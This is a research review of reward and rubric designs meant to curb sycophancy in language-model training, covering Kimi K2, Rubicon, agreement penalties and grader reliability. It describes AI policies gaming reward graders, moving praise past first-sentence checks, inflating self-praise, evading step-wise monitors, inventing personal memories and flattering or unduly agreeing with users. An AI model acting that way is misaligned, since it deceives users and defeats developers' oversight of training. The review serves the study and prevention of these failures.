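Moonshot credits the self-critique method with better creative writing, reasoning and understanding of what users want, but its account of the rubrics includes no ablation comparing K2 with an otherwise identical model trained without the flattery rules. In July 2025, K2 ranked fifth overall and first among open models on LMSYS Arena, a leaderboard based on blind votes by users. A model trained under a ban on opening compliments can therefore still please voters, although a version of K2 that flattered them might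 have ranked higher.

### Rubicon's defence rubric

In *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) trained Rubicon from Qwen3-30B-A3B. They assembled more than 10,000 rubrics but used only about 5,000 training examples. Each dimension of a rubric has a description, a set of score levels and a weight.

Huang and colleagues start with a weighted sum of scores and adjust it in several ways. A saturation function reduces the gain from improving a score that is already high. Suppose a grader marks warmth and accuracy from 1 to 5. In a plain sum, a reply with 5 for warmth and 2 for accuracy beats one with 2 for warmth and 4 for accuracy, by 7 to 6. If warmth stops counting above 3, the first reply gets only 5 and the more accurate one wins. Interaction terms make two scores worth more or less together than apart, so a developer could give warmth extra credit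 only in accurate replies. Critical criteria can act as a veto. Huang and colleagues also stretch the differences between high scores so that the policy can still learn from them. They describe these adjustments in words but do not give the functions.

Huang and colleagues use the veto against flattery. In early training runs, the policy quickly learned to exploit particular criteria. They examined replies with suspiciously high rewards, sorted the recurring tricks, and wrote a "Reward Hacking Defense Rubric" that they applied in all later stages. Under this rubric, a reply gets a null score, whatever its other merits, if it contains "prefatory sycophancy", which they define as gratuitous praise of the user's prompt, or "laudatory self-evaluation".

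The grader's instructions are unusually precise. The grader isolates the response's first sentence and checks whether it praises the user's question. "This is a great question" triggers the veto, but "Artificial intelligence is an interesting field" does not, because it praises the field, not the question. For self-evaluation, the grader looks for set patterns, such as a closing note that the response is well structured. Huang and colleagues call this a deterministic filter, but the instructions they print are a prompt for a language model, which can misapply them.

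Under this rule, the grader receives only the text of the reply and doesn't have to decide whether the question deserved a compliment, which is the hardest part of grading flattery. Banning all such compliments does users very little harm, since a good answer is rarely worse without one. The same approach would do much more harm in feedback on a student's essay, where deserved praise is useful information.

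Huang and colleagues say the defence rubric made training much more stable and let them train for longer, but they give no figures. The finished model scored an average of 5.2 points higher than its starting model across seven benchmarks. Most of the benchmarks test writing, emotional intelligence and instruction following, and none tests sycophancy.

Their results also suggest that rules against flattery could conflict with other goals. When they trained only on rubrics for creativity and empathy, scores on two instruction-following benchmarks fell by about 6 points. Training only on instruction following lowered an emotional intelligence score by 2.2 points. They therefore trained in stages, starting with instruction following.

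One of their sample replies shows that an invented experience can get past the defence rubric. When asked when it had felt most alive, the starting model said that it had no such experiences and offered to help the user reflect on their own. The model trained for a plain, human-sounding style described a solo trek through the Swiss Alps. The rubric for that style rewards an authentic voice and concrete detail but has no criterion for truth, and a veto on praise would not reject the invented memory because it contains none.

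### What a ban on opening praise misses

Suppose a user writes, "Lightning never strikes twice, so I can shelter under a tree that has already been hit, right?" The belief is false and dangerous. Read literally, the two opening-praise rules treat five possible replies as follows:

| Reply | K2's ban | Rubicon's filter | What is wrong with the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Great question! No, lightning can hit that tree again." | Fail | Fail | A needless compliment |
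| "You know your weather. Yes, that tree is safe." | Fail | Pass | Flattery and undue agreement |
| "Yes, that tree is safe. Clever thinking!" | Pass | Pass | Flattery and undue agreement |
| "Yes, that tree is safe." | Pass | Pass | Undue agreement |
| "No, lightning can hit that tree again." | Pass | Pass | Nothing |

Rubicon's filter would reject only the first reply, the one that would have kept the user safe. The second reply passes because it compliments the user instead of the question. K2's core criterion on unwarranted flattery should catch the third reply, if the grader gives that criterion enough weight. The fourth contains no flattery, so only a separate check on accuracy or undue agreement would catch it.

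A policy can satisfy a ban on opening praise by praising the user later in the reply. Suppose the starting policy opens with praise in 40% of replies, praises the user only later in 10%, and doesn't praise in the other half, and that the preference reward is one unit higher for praise wherever it appears, with $\beta = 1$. Ideal training without a ban would produce 58% opening praise and 15% later praise. With a perfectly enforced ban, later praise would rise to 35%. Total flattery would fall by about half, but a test of first sentences alone would show none.

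A policy can also stop praising users but still agree with them unduly, since the two behaviours were largely separate inside the models that Vennemeyer and colleagues studied. Removing the praise may even make the agreement harder to notice, because an effusive opening can warn readers that the assistant is trying to please them.

### How policies exploit rubrics

A more complete rubric would cover later praise and false agreement, but a model may still learn to satisfy the grader without satisfying the rule. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on medical and science questions, each with its own rubric. The reward came from either GPT-4o-mini, which agreed with stronger graders on 76–83% of criteria, or GPT-OSS-120B, which agreed on 92%.

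Every 25 training steps, a panel of three stronger models regraded the replies with the same rubrics. Mahmoud and colleagues took the criteria for which the policy had just started to receive credit and calculated what share of them, by weight, all three models rejected. They call this share the exploitation rate.

| Grader used in training | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
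| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weaker grader, most of the policy's apparent improvement late in training was therefore false credit. Its score on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the training reward kept rising. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern.

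The wrong credits fell into three groups of similar size. Graders gave credit when a reply met only part of a criterion, only implied what was required, or made a related point instead. The stronger grader made about a seventh as many of these mistakes, in nearly the same proportions. The first mistake is a particular risk for K2's core criterion, which covers both flattery and commentary on the conversation. A grader could pass a flattering reply because it contains no such commentary.

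Mahmoud and colleagues found a second problem, which better grading did not solve. Even after training with GPT-OSS-120B as the grader, the three strong models preferred the trained policy to the original on 85.8% of medical prompts when they judged by the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without it. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy's replies gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness.

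Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics encouraged this by mostly rewarding replies for what they include. Criteria of that kind carried 90.2% of the weight, compared with 8.6% for criteria that check correctness or forbid something. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that replies satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of correctness and prohibition criteria they satisfied fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The evidence is correlational, and each configuration had only one training run. Still, the mechanism is plausible, because it is much easier to list the facts a reply should contain than all the ways it could mislead.

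In a typical rubric, a ban on flattery would compete with a long list of things to include. If the ban carried 5% of the weight, adding one fact worth 6% would more than offset the penalty for a compliment. It also matters whether the grader scores criteria separately or holistically. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) compares the two methods, as Gunjal and colleagues do. Separate grading made a medical model's answers about twice as long, and they met 89.6% of the positive criteria instead of 72.9%. The developers chose holistic grading. K2's grader also weighs its rubrics together, which should reduce the policy's reward for padding its replies.

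These experiments used medical and scientific rubrics, none of which included a rule about flattery. Policies exploited the rubrics through extra content and false credit. The experiments are good evidence that policies find gaps between a rubric and its purpose, but they don't show how quickly a policy would find the gaps in a rule against praise.

### Training with a grader that likes praise

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied a case closer to flattery by giving a grader a known weakness. They added a bonus to the ordinary rubric score $J$:

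$$J_{\text{biased}} = J + 0.5\,b$$

Here $b$ is 1 if a second grader finds a chosen feature in the reply and 0 otherwise. One of the features was self-praise, meaning praise for the reply within the reply itself. Because Wang and colleagues recorded $J$ and $b$ separately, they could see when training began to increase the bonus while making the policy, Qwen3-4B, worse at the task.

The policy learned to praise itself in both settings they tried, and its performance suffered:

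| Training | Instruction-following score | Health score |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 31.7 | 42.8 |
| Ordinary rubric reward | 33.3 | 47.4 |
| Rubric reward plus self-praise bonus | 23.7 | 36.1 |

In both settings, the bonus left the model worse than it was before training. But on Arena-Hard, where a language model compares general replies, the self-praising model from the instruction-following run scored 10.5, while the model trained without a bonus scored 8.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that the benchmark's judge favors some of the same features the self-praising model had learned to exploit. A developer who used a similar judge to check for reward hacking could miss it.

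Self-praise also appeared late, around step 478 in the instruction-following run and step 460 in the health run, so a 400-step pilot would have missed it. A bonus for particular words took effect much sooner, around steps 116 and 91. Wang and colleagues link the difference to how often each feature occurred in good replies early in training. In the instruction-following run, the odds that a successful reply contained self-praise were about half those for an unsuccessful one, so ordinary learning initially worked against self-praise.

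Flattery of the user might emerge earlier. If a starting policy often opens good answers with "Great question!", training rewards the compliment along with the answer. The closest test added a bonus for blessing phrases. The policy was exploiting the bonus by step 68 on health questions, but never did on instruction-following tasks, where Wang and colleagues think such phrases were too rare for the policy to discover the bonus. These were single runs with one small model, and the bonus was deliberate. They show what a policy does when its grader rewards praise, but not how much ordinary graders reward it.

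Wang and colleagues also tried to detect the exploitation using only the prompts, rubrics, replies and overall scores. Monitors that examined each training step separately missed three of the six cases. An AI agent that compared early replies with late ones found all six. Its best version dated the start of self-praise to within six steps in both runs. The same kind of comparison could show whether a model trained under a rule against opening praise has moved its compliments from the first sentence to the last.

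### Graders that give way or disagree

Graders are language models and can be sycophantic themselves. *Challenging the Evaluator* (Kim and Khashabi, 2025) tested models in two settings: when a user argued against an answer the model had already given, and when the model saw both positions at once and judged between them. Models were more likely to endorse the user's argument when it came as a follow-up. Detailed reasoning swayed them even when its conclusion was wrong, and casual objections, even without any justification, swayed them more than formal critiques.

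Comparing replies side by side should therefore make K2's grader less likely to give in to an objection than a grader that has to defend an earlier verdict. This offers less protection when the conversation being graded contains pushback, because the grader reads the user's insistence before deciding whether the assistant should have held its position. A casual objection that persuaded the assistant might also persuade the grader.

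The reply itself can also contain persuasion. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) describes a test in which a grader judges the correctness of solutions to mathematics problems that contain persuasive language. Before using a grader as a reward, a developer could adapt the test to flattery by adding a compliment to one of two identical replies and checking whether the grader prefers that one, repeating this for many pairs.

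Even without deliberate persuasion, graders disagree about what counts as sycophancy. In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), three language models graded the same 14,201 pairs of replies for inappropriate agreement. Agreement between the graders, corrected for chance, was between 0.39 and 0.52 (Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect). Yet in all three datasets, all three graders found that the replies people preferred were, on average, more agreeable than the ones they rejected. Graders can therefore be consistent about a whole dataset but unreliable on the single replies that reinforcement learning rewards.

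*PersistBench* (2026), a benchmark of how models use long-term memories about users, compared its sycophancy grader's pass-or-fail verdicts with human labels on 50 replies and found that they agreed 78% of the time. The reported precision and recall imply that the grader missed 6 of 31 sycophantic replies and wrongly failed 5 of 19 acceptable ones. The sample is small, but if a veto like Rubicon's relied on a grader with that error rate, about a quarter of acceptable replies would lose their whole reward. Rubicon's narrow rule about first sentences should be much easier to apply, which is a good reason to reserve the veto for similarly narrow rules.

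Asking the grader for facts instead of a verdict may reduce these errors. In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026), the grader records the assistant's position before and after the user pushes back, and is told not to decide whether a reply is sycophantic. The researchers then calculate the sycophancy rate from those records. A reward could work the same way, with a fixed formula that deducts points when the assistant abandons a correct answer. This would work better for undue agreement than for flattery, since a compliment involves no change of position to record.

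### Changing the rubric during training

Huang and colleagues wrote their defence rubric after seeing how the policy cheated, and later systems automate such revisions. *AMARIS* (2026) uses a language model to examine individual replies, identify the flaw in the rubric that may have encouraged a bad one, and propose a change. Its prompt template includes a placeholder rubric with the items "+1 The model acknowledges the user's premise" and "-2 The model exhibits sycophancy." Because the penalty is vague, a grader may not apply it to a reply that accepts a false premise, and the reply then gains a point for its mistake.

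Revising a rubric during training may also improve a model more than training on the final rubric from the start. *MetaRubric* (2026) reports that revising a rubric throughout training raised a model's score on difficult HealthBench questions from 8.83 to 13.02. Retraining from the start with the finished rubric reached only 9.04, or 5% of the gain. On a dental benchmark, retraining recovered about a fifth of the gain. One explanation is that each revision addressed errors the model was making at the time. If the same holds for flattery, a developer who copied Moonshot's or Rubicon's published rules might benefit much less than the original developers did, because a different model will flatter in different ways.

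*Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes a random subset of criteria at each training step, so that the policy never optimises against exactly the same rubric twice. This makes any one criterion harder to exploit, but it would also weaken a ban on flattery. If the rule were absent from a third of steps, the policy could flatter without penalty then. A developer would probably want to exempt the rule from removal or increase its penalty.

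*RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in rubrics before reinforcement learning begins. For a rule against opening praise, the obvious repairs would be to cover the whole reply and add a criterion against endorsing false claims. These changes would close the gaps in the lightning example, but a grader who previously needed only the first sentence would now need to know the facts and have a standard for deserved praise.

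### Independent tests of Kimi K2

The indirect evidence gives reason to doubt that K2's rules would remove sycophancy, but K2 has a reputation for frankness. *Kimi K2 personal review part 1*, a user's post on the forum LessWrong, quotes K2 as replying, "What you need right now is not validation, but immediate clinical help."

Sam Paech, an AI researcher, built Spiral-Bench to test whether models encourage users' delusions. It consists of 30 simulated conversations of 20 turns each. According to The Decoder's *Spiral-Bench shows which AI models most strongly reinforce users' delusional thinking*, K2 plays the user, a trusting and easily influenced "seeker" who may pursue conspiracy theories or wild ideas. If K2 is also the model under test, it is talking to another copy of itself. It might interpret that copy's messages unusually easily or go along with them unusually often, and either would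 make its score hard to compare with those of other models.

Even a fair score could not show that the flattery rules were responsible for K2's result. Those rules don't directly address delusions, so a model could avoid every compliment and still tell a user that the television news contains secret messages. K2's training also included a grader for unsupported factual claims, a safety programme with simulated attacks, and a large set of checkable problems, any of which could make a model less willing to endorse a false belief.

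General capability is another possible explanation. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) ranks 17 models by how often they are sycophantic. Among the 12 with scores on the LMArena leaderboard (formerly LMSYS Arena), those with higher scores were markedly less sycophantic. K2 was near the top of that leaderboard when Moonshot released it, so it would probably do fairly well on a sycophancy test even if its rubrics had never mentioned flattery.

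To find out whether the flattery rules reduced sycophancy, Moonshot would have to train two copies of the model from the same checkpoint, with those rules in only one copy's rubric. It would then have to count compliments anywhere in the replies, as well as agreement with true and false claims. Testing K2 at successive stages of training, as Yang and colleagues did with three smaller models, would at least show whether sycophancy fell during reinforcement learning. Testing Moonshot's later models would not isolate the effect of the rules, because a new version can differ in its pretraining data, fine-tuning and reward.

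## Controlled experiments with agreement penalties

Moonshot and the Rubicon researchers published no controlled test of their rules against flattery, but other groups have changed the reward in related ways and measured the effect. The two earliest trials tested their changed rewards with best-of-N sampling, and later trials used theirs to train models.

### Asking a preference model for the truth

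Sharma and colleagues started by finding out what existing preference data rewarded. They took 15,000 pairs of replies from hh-rlhf, a dataset of human choices that Anthropic collected, and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and whether a reply matched the user's beliefs. They then fitted a logistic regression:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i\Big)$$

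Here $\phi_i$ is 1 if reply A shows more of feature $i$, −1 if reply B does, and 0 if they do not differ. The fitted $\alpha_i$ measures how much the feature affects people's choices. The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the same data. No single feature changed the probability of a choice by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest features, but truthfulness also made a reply more likely to be chosen.

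Some of that preference for agreement is legitimate, because users are often right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* examined 18,060 interactions from the same dataset and found that people chose the more agreeable reply 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9% of the time. The margin was 14.5 points when the user made a valid factual claim and 3.4 points when the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim. In votes from Chatbot Arena, where users judge replies to their own prompts, the margin for invalid moral claims was 23.4 points. Penalizing all agreement would therefore remove much useful signal from the first dataset, while the Chatbot Arena data needs a strong correction on moral questions.

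Sharma and colleagues then changed the reward. They sampled 32 replies to each prompt from a version of Claude 1.3 trained only to be helpful, and used the preference model behind Claude 2 to pick the best of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 32. They repeated the selection with the same preference model, but started each conversation it scored with a short exchange in which the user asks for truthful answers and the assistant agrees. This exchange is close to a written rule, but it changes the preference model's score instead of adding a separate term with its own weight.

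In best-of-N sampling, the ordinary preference model consistently picked more sycophantic replies than the prompted one. It still reduced two of the three kinds of sycophancy measured. As N increased, the chosen replies became less likely to follow a user's wrong guess or repeat a wrong poet's name. But repetition of the wrong name increased during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2. The reversal could have several causes, because the starting model and the prompts differed between the two cases, but it is a reason not to assume that a best-of-N result will hold in training.

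A harder test used 266 common misconceptions and a model instructed to endorse them convincingly. For each misconception, Sharma and colleagues sampled 4,096 replies and kept the highest-scoring one. On the hardest misconceptions, the ordinary preference model chose a reply that endorsed the error about 75% of the time. A hypothetical perfect judge that always prefers a truthful reply would still have chosen an endorsement about 25% of the time, because in those cases none of the 4,096 replies corrected the user. Across all the misconceptions, asking the preference model for truthful answers helped somewhat, but the perfect judge did much better than the ordinary model.

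### Subtracting a sycophancy score

Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, gave sycophancy a separate score and weight. They used UltraRM, an open reward model with 13 billion parameters, and trained a probe on its activations. The probe is a one-layer classifier that learns from labelled examples to tell sycophantic replies from others. They subtracted its score $S$ from the ordinary reward $R$:

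$$\hat R = R - \lambda S$$

The two scores have different scales, so Papadatos and Freedman set $\lambda$ by comparing how much each one varies. They generated 32 comments on each of a set of poems, measured the standard deviation of both scores for each poem, and chose $\lambda$ so that the penalty's average standard deviation was 0.75 times the reward's. If the scores vary independently, the penalty then accounts for 36% of the variance in the total. This also deals with the problem that Lamparth and colleagues describe, because a reward model whose scores varied twice as much would get a penalty twice as large.

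The experiment tested the new reward on 300 poems, using another open model, OpenChat-3.5, to write the feedback. The user said they liked the poem, said they disliked it, or gave no opinion, and GPT-4 judged which feedback was most positive. Sycophancy was measured by how much more often feedback became more positive after "I really like the poem" than after "I really dislike the poem". As N rose to 32, this gap grew under the ordinary reward and shrank under the penalised one.

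The gap measures how much feedback changes with the user's remark, not whether the poem deserves the praise, so a model that called every poem a masterpiece would have a gap near zero. Papadatos and Freedman tried only one setting of $\lambda$ and left the trade-off with performance to future work, so the trial does not show whether the feedback stayed useful. They also tested the probe only on replies from an unchanged model, not from one being trained against the penalty.

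### Separating pressure from evidence

Mohsin and colleagues trained models with an agreement penalty. They built 800 groups of prompts on mathematics, physics, general opinion and political science to teach the models to respond to evidence but not to pressure. Each group contains a question and two evidence passages that support opposite answers.

One group pairs the question of whether governments should introduce a universal basic income with two passages. One passage describes a Finnish pilot in which recipients reported less stress and stayed in work as often as a control group. The other cites research that such programmes reduce the labour supply by 10–15%. The model first answers the question after reading each passage, with no user opinion in the prompt, to give a baseline answer for each side. If a classifier does not find that the two answers contradict each other, the researchers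 regenerate them, and they discard the group after five failed attempts.

Next, a user asserts that a basic income would reduce poverty. The user is a student interested in economics at the lowest level of pressure, an economist at the middle level, and a Nobel laureate who adds "Surely you agree?" at the highest. Each level is paired with each of the two passages, which gives six prompts. The user's opinion is the same in all six, so the evidence supports it in three and contradicts it in the other three.

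The reward compares each reply with the baseline answer for the same passage, which discourages stubbornness. A model that ignores the passages will miss the target in about half the prompts.

The protection has two limits. The baseline is the model's own answer, so if that answer is wrong, training teaches the model to repeat its mistake under pressure. Also, all the evidence in these prompts comes from the passage, while the user contributes only an opinion and sometimes a credential. A model could therefore do well in training by ignoring everything users say, including good arguments.

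### What the reward pays for

The same small classifier supplies most of the reward. Let $b$ be the baseline answer for the passage in the prompt, $o$ the user's opinion and $y$ the reply. Let $e$ be the classifier's probability that $b$ entails $y$, and $c$ its probability that $b$ contradicts $y$. The five terms are:

| Term | Value | Intended effect |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure resistance, $R_p$ | $1-c$ | The reply does not depart from the baseline |
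| Context fidelity, $R_c$ | $e$ | The reply says what the passage supports |
| Position consistency, $R_{pos}$ | $e-c$ if the passage opposes the user, otherwise 0 | The reply takes a side instead of staying neutral |
| Agreement penalty, $R_g$ | 1 for hedging language, plus the probability that $o$ entails $y$ | The reply neither hedges nor echoes the user |
| Factual correctness, $R_q$ | $e$, in mathematics and physics only | The reply is accurate |

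For mathematics and physics, the total reward is

$$R = w_q R_q + w_c R_c + w_p R_p + w_{pos} R_{pos} - w_g R_g$$

On the other questions there is no correctness term, and its weight goes to pressure resistance:

$$R = (w_q + w_p) R_p + w_c R_c + w_{pos} R_{pos} - w_g R_g$$

The terms overlap, although Mohsin and colleagues say that each targets a separate fault. Context fidelity and factual correctness are the same quantity. When the passage opposes the user, position consistency is $e - c$, which equals $R_c + R_p - 1$. All the terms except the agreement penalty therefore weight the same two numbers, $e$ and $c$, in different ways.

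The agreement penalty also applies when the evidence supports the user. Suppose the passage favours a basic income, the user does too, and the classifier is always certain and correct. Three possible replies would then score as follows:

| Reply | $R_p$ | $R_c$ | $R_g$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the user | 1 | 1 | 1 | $w_q + w_p + w_c - w_g$ |
| Describes the debate without taking a side or hedging | 1 | 0 | 0 | $w_q + w_p$ |
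| Disagrees with the user | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Agreeing earns more reward than disagreeing as long as $w_g$ is smaller than the other three weights combined, but it earns more than the evasive reply only if $w_c$ is larger than $w_g$. With a larger agreement penalty, the model would learn to be evasive when a user is right. Mohsin and colleagues say they chose the weights through ablations, experiments that remove one part at a time, but they do not publish the values, so readers cannot check which reply earns the most reward.

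This reward also replaces the preference reward, so only the KL penalty keeps the model close to its ordinary behaviour. The trial therefore cannot show how large an agreement penalty must be to outweigh people's preference for agreeable replies, or how much such a penalty would reduce the benefit of preference training.

### Two phases of training

Training starts with supervised fine-tuning on the baseline answers, so that the model learns to answer from the passage, and continues with GRPO on groups of four replies. Mohsin and colleagues added the fine-tuning after a failed early run in which the model drifted into short, hedged replies of fewer than 60 tokens. These replies all received similar rewards, which left the model little to learn from. They also strengthened the KL penalty and gave zero reward to any reply under 60 words.

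Fine-tuning alone increased sycophancy as measured by the pressure sycophancy score, which estimates how far a reply to the student contradicts the reply to the Nobel laureate when the passage is the same. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1, the score rose from 0.030 to 0.143 after fine-tuning, although the paper describes this as a modest improvement. Reinforcement learning with GRPO then lowered the score to 0.031, so by this measure it mainly reversed the increase from fine-tuning.

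Stance consistency, the share of pressured replies that do not clearly contradict the baseline answer, is easier to interpret. Across seven models, it rose from 96.1% to 97.2% on factual questions and from 94.2% to 96.6% on opinion questions. The gains were small because the models seldom contradicted their baseline answers to begin with. They were larger under strong pressure. For example, when a supposed Nobel laureate pressed an opinion, Llama-3.1's consistency rose from 88.7% to 95.2%.

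On opinion questions where the passage supported the user, Llama-3.1's consistency rose from 94.1% to 97.3%, so training did not make it contradict those users more often. However, replies that avoid taking a side also count as consistent, so the measure would not detect the evasiveness that a large agreement penalty could encourage.

### Removing one term at a time

Mohsin and colleagues retrained Llama-3.1 several times, leaving out one part each time, to see what each term contributed. They used four measures. Pressure drift is the score described above. Faithfulness is the probability that the baseline entails the pressured reply. Separation is the probability that replies to opposite passages contradict each other. Generic agreement is the sum of hedging and entailment by the user's opinion, as in the agreement penalty.

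| Training | Pressure drift (lower is better) | Faithfulness (higher is better) | Separation (higher is better) | Generic agreement (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 0.031 | 0.182 | 0.421 | 0.000 |
| No pressure resistance | 0.155 | 0.175 | 0.408 | 0.007 |
| No context fidelity | 0.048 | 0.093 | 0.413 | 0.000 |
| No position consistency | 0.037 | 0.171 | 0.243 | 0.000 |
| No agreement penalty | 0.034 | 0.183 | 0.419 | 0.287 |
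| No factual correctness | 0.040 | 0.152 | 0.417 | 0.000 |
| No fine-tuning phase | 0.118 | 0.084 | 0.201 | 0.093 |

Removing a term from the reward usually worsens one measure and leaves the others almost unchanged. Mohsin and colleagues take this as evidence that the terms control independent behaviours. But the measures come from the same classifier as the reward, and several have nearly the same formula as a term, so a measure can be expected to get worse when training stops rewarding it, whether or not the underlying behaviour is separate. Removing context fidelity also had different effects from removing factual correctness, even though the two terms have the same formula. The simplest explanation is that they have different weights and that only context fidelity applies to opinion questions.

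Removing the agreement penalty had the largest effect on any measure, raising generic agreement from 0 to 0.287. Before training, Llama-3.1's generic agreement score was 0 on factual questions and 0.071 on opinion questions, so the remaining reward terms evidently pushed it towards replies that hedge or echo the user. A developer using such a reward would need something to counteract this effect.

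The ban on hedging, rather than the penalty for echoing the user, may have counteracted it. Mohsin and colleagues checked their measures on artificial replies that asserted the user's opinion every time, and generic agreement was only 0.008. One likely reason is that the classifier tests whether the opinion entails the reply, and a reply that agrees and then cites the Finnish pilot says more than the opinion entails. If the measure barely responds to open agreement, most of the rise to 0.287 must come from hedging. Because of the same weakness, the penalty would miss undue agreement as well as many replies that agree with the user for good reason.

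Other figures cast doubt on the measures themselves. Separation is an average of probabilities, so it cannot be negative, yet its reported value after fine-tuning is −0.775 for Llama-3.1 and −0.621 for DeepSeek-R1. An appendix instead defines separation as the correlation between faithfulness and the level of pressure, which can be negative. It also reverses the meaning of faithfulness, so that a high value means the model ignores the passage.

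The check on artificial replies appears to use the appendix's definitions. Under the main definition, replies copied from the baselines should have a separation close to 1, because the baselines contradict each other with an average probability of 0.957, but the reported separation is 0. The check therefore does not validate the measures in the main results. Those results also probably contain an error, because each of the trained Llama-3.1's four scores is the same for factual and opinion questions to four decimal places. These classifier-based scores deserve much less weight than results on tests that other people designed.

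### Results on other tests

SycophancyEval provides such a test. Its prompts look quite different from the training prompts, and Sharma and colleagues designed it years before this reward. Mohsin and colleagues compared five models before and after training, with 200 questions for each type of sycophancy:

| Model | Follows the user's wrong guess | Gives way when asked "Are you sure?" | Feedback gap |
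|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 (8B) | 71.5% → 55.0% | 0% → 0% | 0.5 → −1.8 points |
| Llama-3 (8B) | 78.1% → 61.2% | 4.7% → 1.2% | 9.3 → 3.1 points |
| Mistral-7B | 80.3% → 64.1% | 6.2% → 1.9% | 11.4 → 4.7 points |
| Qwen2.5 (7B) | 69.4% → 53.1% | 1.8% → 0.7% | 4.8 → 1.4 points |
| Gemma-2 (9B) | 74.8% → 58.9% | 3.1% → 0.9% | 7.1 → 2.8 points |

(The feedback gap is how much more often feedback is positive when the user claims to have written the work.)

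After training, the models followed wrong guesses about 16 to 17 points less often, which is the best evidence in the trial that the training changed more than the classifier's scores. This drop is substantial, but the trained models still followed the wrong guess more than half the time. The other improvements are small, partly because the models started with low rates.

A percentage calculated from 200 questions should be a multiple of 0.5, but the first-column percentages for four of the five models are not. Mohsin and colleagues may have excluded some replies or averaged several runs, but they mention neither.

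They also wrote 200 prompts in which the pressure is part of a story. In one, a user says that a physics teacher called it an established law that hot water freezes faster than cold, and asks whether the teacher is right. For Llama-3.1, training raised average stance consistency from 95.4% to 97.4% on factual questions and from 92.1% to 94.2% on opinion questions. But on opinion questions where the user had invested years in a view, consistency slipped from 93.4% to 93.1%. The training prompts used credentials to pressure the model, and the resistance it learned apparently did not extend to emotional pressure.

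The improvement was similarly limited on ELEPHANT, where validation and indirectness fell by 11 to 18 points but framing and moral sycophancy did not improve. Mohsin and colleagues report these results only in their conclusion, without a table. The pattern makes sense, however, because learning to resist a confident expert does little to prepare a model to challenge a user's assumptions or judge both sides of a quarrel consistently.

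The two improvements are also less impressive than they look. The reward penalised hedging directly, so the fall in indirectness is unsurprising. A model can also lower its validation score just by becoming colder. Mohsin and colleagues did not test whether the trained models remained helpful, and such a test would have distinguished a more honest model from a curt one.

### Reversing a rubric

Mohsin and colleagues used a classifier and formulas, but developers such as Moonshot use written rubrics. *From Preference Data to Personalization* tested how much a rubric's content matters. The researchers picked 20 values, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony, that seemed likely to make a grader favour sycophantic replies. Claude Opus wrote a rubric for each value and another for its opposite. The instructions contained no mention of sycophancy, but some of the rubrics encouraged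 it. The social harmony rubric favoured replies that avoid contentious corrections, even when the user has the facts wrong.

They used each rubric as the reward for a separate copy of the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, and trained one further copy with a neutral grader. After 1,000 steps, the models' average rates of inappropriate agreement were:

| Rubric | Inappropriate agreement |
|---|---|
| Emphasises the value | 39.9% |
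| Neutral | 37.9% |
| Emphasises its opposite | 36.9% |

For each of the 20 values, the model trained to express it inappropriately agreed more often than the model trained on its opposite. The average difference grew from 0.3 points at step 10 to 1.7 at step 500 and 3.0 at step 1,000, so longer training might have widened it further. The largest difference was 6.0 points, for supportiveness. In a repeat of the experiment with 20 randomly chosen values, some differences were in the opposite direction.

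The result was consistent, which is good evidence that a rubric's wording can cause sycophancy even when its author did not intend it. The experiment is less encouraging about a remedy, because rewarding the opposite of agreeable values reduced inappropriate agreement by only about one point compared with the neutral grader. A rule that names undue agreement might work better, but the experiment did not test one. The test set also contained no claims labelled as valid, so the experiment could not show whether the less agreeable models had begun to dispute users' correct claims.

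### Rewards for correct answers

Another option is to reward accuracy, but results from Yang and colleagues suggest that this does not always reduce sycophancy. After preference training, the open models OLMo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B went through a further stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded answers a program can check. During this stage, the rate at which OLMo 3 sided with users' opinions rose from 81.8% to 93.5%, and the rate at which it abandoned correct answers under pressure rose from 63.8% to 67.9%. Tülu 3 changed by less than two percentage points on both tests. The reward did not prevent OLMo 3's increase, but it may not have caused it either, because no copy of the model received the same amount of extra training without this kind of reward.

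Rewarding how a model reasons before it answers a misleading prompt may work better than adding a penalty for agreement. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) reports accuracy gains of 31.9% to 46.4% over untreated models in sycophancy tests on Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. Ordinary GRPO also beat methods based on supervised fine-tuning. Simply telling the models to reason step by step lowered accuracy by up to 6.4%, possibly because longer reasoning returns to the user's suggestion without giving the model a way to evaluate it.

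### When no single reply looks sycophantic

All the agreement penalties above depend on a grader being able to recognise sycophancy in an individual reply. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) describes an experiment where this failed, using models trained by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected replies without a separate reward model. Sycophancy increased even though very few of the training examples looked sycophantic on their own. Neither filtering the data nor penalising individual answers helped.

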